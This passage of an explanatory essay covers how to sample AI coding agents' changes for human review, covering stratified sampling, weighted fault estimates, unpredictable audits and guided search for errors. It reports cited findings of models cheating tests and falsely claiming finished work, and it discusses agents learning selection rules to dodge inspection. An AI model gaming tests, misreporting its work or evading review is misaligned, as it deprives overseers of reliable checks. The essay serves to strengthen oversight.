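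Agents' summaries of their work may influence which items reviewers inspect, even when the summaries are not a formal selection criterion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which features of agents' pull request descriptions were associated with how much people engaged with the changes. When reviewers choose changes by their descriptions, the agents that wrote those descriptions partly determine what gets reviewed.

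### A plan with three groups

Suppose 60 of the week's 1,200 changes touch payments or permissions, and other signals flag another 240. The reviewers read all 60 in the first group, a random 60 of the 240 flagged changes (25%), and a random 40 of the remaining 900 (4.4%). This takes the same 40 hours as before.

If there is one faulty change, the chance that somebody opens it depends on where it is likely to be:

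chance of opening = P(payments or permissions) × 1 + P(flagged) × 0.25 + P(neither) × 0.044.

The last column of the table multiplies this chance by a recognition rate of 30%.

| Chances that the fault is in payments or permissions, flagged, neither | Somebody opens it | Somebody finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 58% | 18% |
| 5%, 20%, 75% | 13% | 4% |
| 1%, 9%, 90% | 7% | 2% |

In the middle row, the chances match the group sizes, so the signals carry no information and the plan does no better than a random draw. In the bottom row, the signals point away from the fault, and the plan does about half as well as a random draw.

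The recognition rate probably varies between the groups. Reviewers can prepare specific questions about payments, which should help them notice faults there. Among the 900, faults may be rare and reviewers have no particular suspicion, and each of these conditions made people miss more in experiments. In practice, reviewers often miss faults even in the changes they open. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research on Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved.

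The plan makes the rounding change harder to find. The invoice code calculates charges but doesn't take payments, so the change is outside the first group. Suppose the change is also below the size limit, the AI reviewers agree that it is fine, and its summary matches the diff in a crude comparison. It is then one of the 900, with a 4.4% chance of being read, compared with 13% under random sampling. If the company had counted invoice calculations as payments, somebody would certainly have opened it.

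If the signals are as good as in the top row, skipping the 900 and reading 100 flagged changes instead of 60 raises the chance of opening the faulty change only from 58% to 62.5%. In the bottom row, it lowers the chance from 7% to 5%. The reviewers would also learn nothing about three-quarters of the week's work, so they could not tell which row described their signals.

Meta lets some changes through without human review. By the time of the paper, its system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The system can approve changes in the safer half of the risk scores if they come from AI instructions with a strong record. The default limit is the safest 20% for changes from other AI instructions and the safest 5% for changes that people write. Each change must also pass other checks, including an AI review for most kinds of change.

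Adams and colleagues report that the changes this system reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The system selects low-risk changes, so these figures don't show that automatic review works as well as human review. They do suggest that the selection removes most of the changes that cause visible trouble. Less visible faults could still get through. For example, Meta's AI reviewer treats rewrites that don't alter behaviour as safe, and an AI that overlooked half-cents might put the rounding change in that category. Meta could check for such faults by having people read a random sample of the changes that the system approved.

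### Estimating the total from an uneven sample

Suppose the reviewers find two faults among the 60 changes to payments and permissions, one among the 60 flagged changes they read, and one among the 40 others. They can't give these four faults equal weight when estimating how many of the week's changes are faulty, because the chance of reading a change differed between the groups.

Each find stands for one divided by its chance of being read, a method known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The reviewers read every change in the first group, so its two faults count as two. They read a quarter of the flagged changes, so the fault there counts as four. They read 40 of the other 900, so the fault there counts as 900/40 = 22.5. The total is

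2 + 4 + 22.5 = 28.5.

If the reviewers ignored the groups, they would calculate 4/160 × 1,200 = 30, which is close only by coincidence. If three of the four finds were in the first group, one in the flagged group and none in the rest, that calculation would still give 30, but the weighted estimate would be seven.

One faulty change, drawn by chance, accounts for 22.5 of the estimated 28.5 faulty changes. The estimate would have been six if the reviewers had drawn a sound change instead, and 51 if they had drawn one more faulty change from the 900. Even if the 900 contained exactly 22 faulty changes every week, a sample of 40 would include none of them in 36% of weeks, one in 38%, and two or more in 26%. When the sample contains one faulty change, the 95% confidence interval for the number among the 900 runs from one to about 116.

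Finding nothing among the 40 wouldn't be reassuring either. The clean-sample bound would still allow up to 63 faulty changes among the 900.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every fault they read. If they notice only 30%, the estimate rises from 28.5 to 95 and is just as unstable. Reviewers can make the estimate more stable by combining data from several weeks. Over four weeks, they would read 160 of 3,600 changes in the third group, which roughly halves the relative error. This works only if the agents and the signals stay much the same during those weeks.

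### Does training leave the faults that reviewers miss?

The signals may also become less useful over time. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI agents research how to make more advanced AI safe. They argue that faults in the agents' work might be unusually hard for reviewers to catch, and that the research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent deliberately sabotages it.

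Their argument starts from the fact that developers train agents partly on human feedback, which rewards work that people approve of. On some tasks, people's judgement is wrong in consistent ways, so they approve some faulty work. Training therefore discourages only the errors that people notice, and the errors that remain in the agents' work are concentrated among the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch.

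Suppose, for example, that an agent makes 100 faults that are easy to notice and 100 that are hard to notice. Reviewers notice 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and training removes faults in the same proportions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 100 | 20 |
| Hard faults | 100 | 90 |
| Faults that reviewers notice | 90 | 25 |
| Faults that reviewers miss | 110 | 85 |

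Training has made the work better, since the number of faults that reviewers notice has fallen by 72% and the number they miss has fallen by 23%. But the share of faults they notice has also halved, from 45% to 23%, so a company that judged quality by what its reviewers found would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research. This kind of selection alone does not establish that. In the example, reviewers would miss more faults than before only if training increased the number of hard faults from 100 to at least about 118. Training might do this by rewarding persuasive write-ups, for example, which could make weak results harder to question.

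The paper offers little direct evidence about which errors remain. It cites reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These rates show that agents often produce misleading work under difficult conditions, but not that the errors are hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. OpenAI's AI reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, as the argument predicts, but this may be because a model is bad at detecting its own mistakes.

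Developers also train coding agents on automatic tests, which don't depend on what people notice. This helps with faults the tests cover, but not with those that the tests don't cover and human judges don't notice, such as the rounding change.

People also learn from their reviewers, so human work is selected in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but they think training optimises agents for approval more strongly than review optimises people.

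Another reply is that people usually discover mistakes later and correct them. According to the paper, this is true in most fields, but a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake. Billing is a less extreme case, since a customer who is charged twice will complain and the company can refund the money. But customers may not complain about half-cent errors, so the company can't rely on complaints to find them.

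Researchers could help judge this argument by giving the same reviewers work from one model at several stages of its training and using tests hidden from the agent to establish which work was faulty. The argument would gain support if reviewers recognized a smaller share of the faulty work at later stages. Bowkis and colleagues propose a different experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show which deliberate errors escape review, but the errors that remain after ordinary training may be different.

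Fixing the faults that reviewers find can, like training, select for the ones they miss. Suppose that whenever the billing reviewers find a fault, an engineer adds a line to the agents' instructions to prevent it. Most finds come from payments and permissions, where the reviewers read everything, so those faults become rare. Faults among the 900 continue because hardly anyone sees them. After some months, the most likely place for a fault could shift from the top row of the earlier table towards the bottom one. If the company kept the same plan, the chance that a reviewer opens the faulty item would fall from 58% to 7%.

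The corrections are still worth making, because they prevent real faults, but fewer finds each week wouldn't mean that the whole system had improved.

### Inspection that nobody can predict

The PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires financial auditors to make part of their work unpredictable from year to year. They might test an account they would normally consider too small or too safe, change the timing of their checks, or arrive unannounced. *AS 2401* gives the example of counting a company's cash without warning.

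The rule exists partly because people who commit fraud try to hide it. An employee who knows that auditors examine only payments above $10,000 can steal in smaller amounts. The PCAOB also notes that a procedure that is good at detecting honest errors may not detect fraud. It doesn't say how much of an audit should be unpredictable, and neither standard measures how much fraud the practice catches.

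To catch honest mistakes, reviewers need only a random sample that includes changes they consider safe, because an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to avoid inspection. Keeping the selection rule secret matters more if agents could learn it, for example because the company stores it in the same repository as the code or uses review results to train or instruct them. Developers who want quick approval might also learn to keep their agents' changes below a size limit.

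The three-group plan already includes an unpredictable part, the 40 changes that reviewers draw at random from the 900. This gives every change in the week at least a 4.4% chance of being read, whatever its features. The reviewers should make the draw after the agents have submitted their work.

Reviewers can also vary what they check for. One week they might compare old and new invoice totals, and the next they might look at settings outside the repository or ask what else uses a changed function. This may help more than varying which changes they sample, because a reviewer who doesn't think of rounding will miss a rounding error whichever changes she picks. Nobody has tested this on agents' work.

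### Guided search for unknown errors

If faults tend to occur together, reviewers can use each fault they find to decide where to look next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an early method of this kind for models that sort items into categories. The method searches for "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is confident but wrong. In the paper's example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats relies on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

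The method first sorts the items into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then checks one random item from each group by asking somebody who knows the right answer. After that, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest score, checks another item from it, and updates the scores. Leaving out some adjustments, the score is

score = average value of the finds so far + √(2 × ln(total checks) / checks in this group).

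The second part is larger for groups that have had few checks, so the method doesn't settle on one group too early. An error counts as 1, minus a penalty for the time it takes to check. The method also gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked items.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs and on three collections of text, allowing it to check 20% of the items under consideration. It did better than checking items at random, those least like the training data, or those the model was least sure of. In the picture test, it soon selected fewer white cats, which the model had learned to recognise, and more white and brown dogs.

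The poor result for low confidence also matters for agents. If a company asks an agent which changes it is unsure about, an agent that considers the new rounding function equivalent to the old one has no reason to mention it.

Guided search works only if errors cluster and the available features show where. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that otherwise no method can beat blind search. Agents' errors may cluster more often than people's do, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same underlying model are likely to make related mistakes. But those mistakes may also be unlike human ones, so features that people choose from experience could fail to show where they are. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

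The method also works less well when faults are rare. With about four finds a week, it would spread the billing reviewers' checks fairly evenly across the groups for a long time. Suppose they have made 50 checks, with two finds in 20 checks of tax changes and none in five checks of login changes. Ignoring the time each check takes, tax scores 0.73 (0.10 for its find rate plus 0.63 for uncertainty), and login scores 1.25, all of it for uncertainty. The method would choose login next, because two finds in tax are too few to outweigh the greater uncertainty about login.

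Lakkaraju and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that the person checking always knows the right answer. They suggest asking several people when one might be wrong. In code review, however, several people may miss the same kinds of fault, and the method would then steer them away from the group where they keep missing them.

### After a chance find

Suppose the only fault the reviewers found among the 900 was the rounding change. A reviewer who once worked in finance happened to open it and recognised the problem. The company should first search past work for other changes to rounding.

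Finding a fault in the sample is also a reason to trust the signals less, although the counts are too small to be conclusive. If the signals worked as well as in the top row of the table, the two faults in payments and permissions would be about half of the week's total. The 900 would then contain about one fault, and a sample of 40 would have had only about a 4% chance of including it. If the signals carried no information, the same two faults would suggest about 40 in the whole week, with 30 among the 900, and the sample would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one.

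The reviewers can then look for a signal that would have picked out the rounding change. "Changes rounding" is too narrow, because it would find only the same fault. Broader signals, such as "replaces one of the company's own functions" or "can alter an amount on an invoice", might reveal related faults. Before adopting either signal, the reviewers should apply it to earlier weeks and count how many changes it flags and how many other known faults it catches. A signal that flags 400 changes a week to catch one fault would not save them any time.

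The reviewers could also move 20 of next week's readings from the flagged group to the 900 unflagged changes. This would lower the chance of opening a faulty change from 58% to 56% if the signals are good, and raise it from 7% to 8.5% if they point the wrong way. Each fault found among the 900 would then represent 15 faults instead of 22.5, so the estimate would vary less. The company can move more readings if the unflagged sample keeps turning up faults, and move them back if several weeks pass without any.

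The reviewers should count the faults from the look-back search separately. They opened the changes in that search because of the first find, so giving each of these faults a weight of 22.5 would make the estimate far too high.
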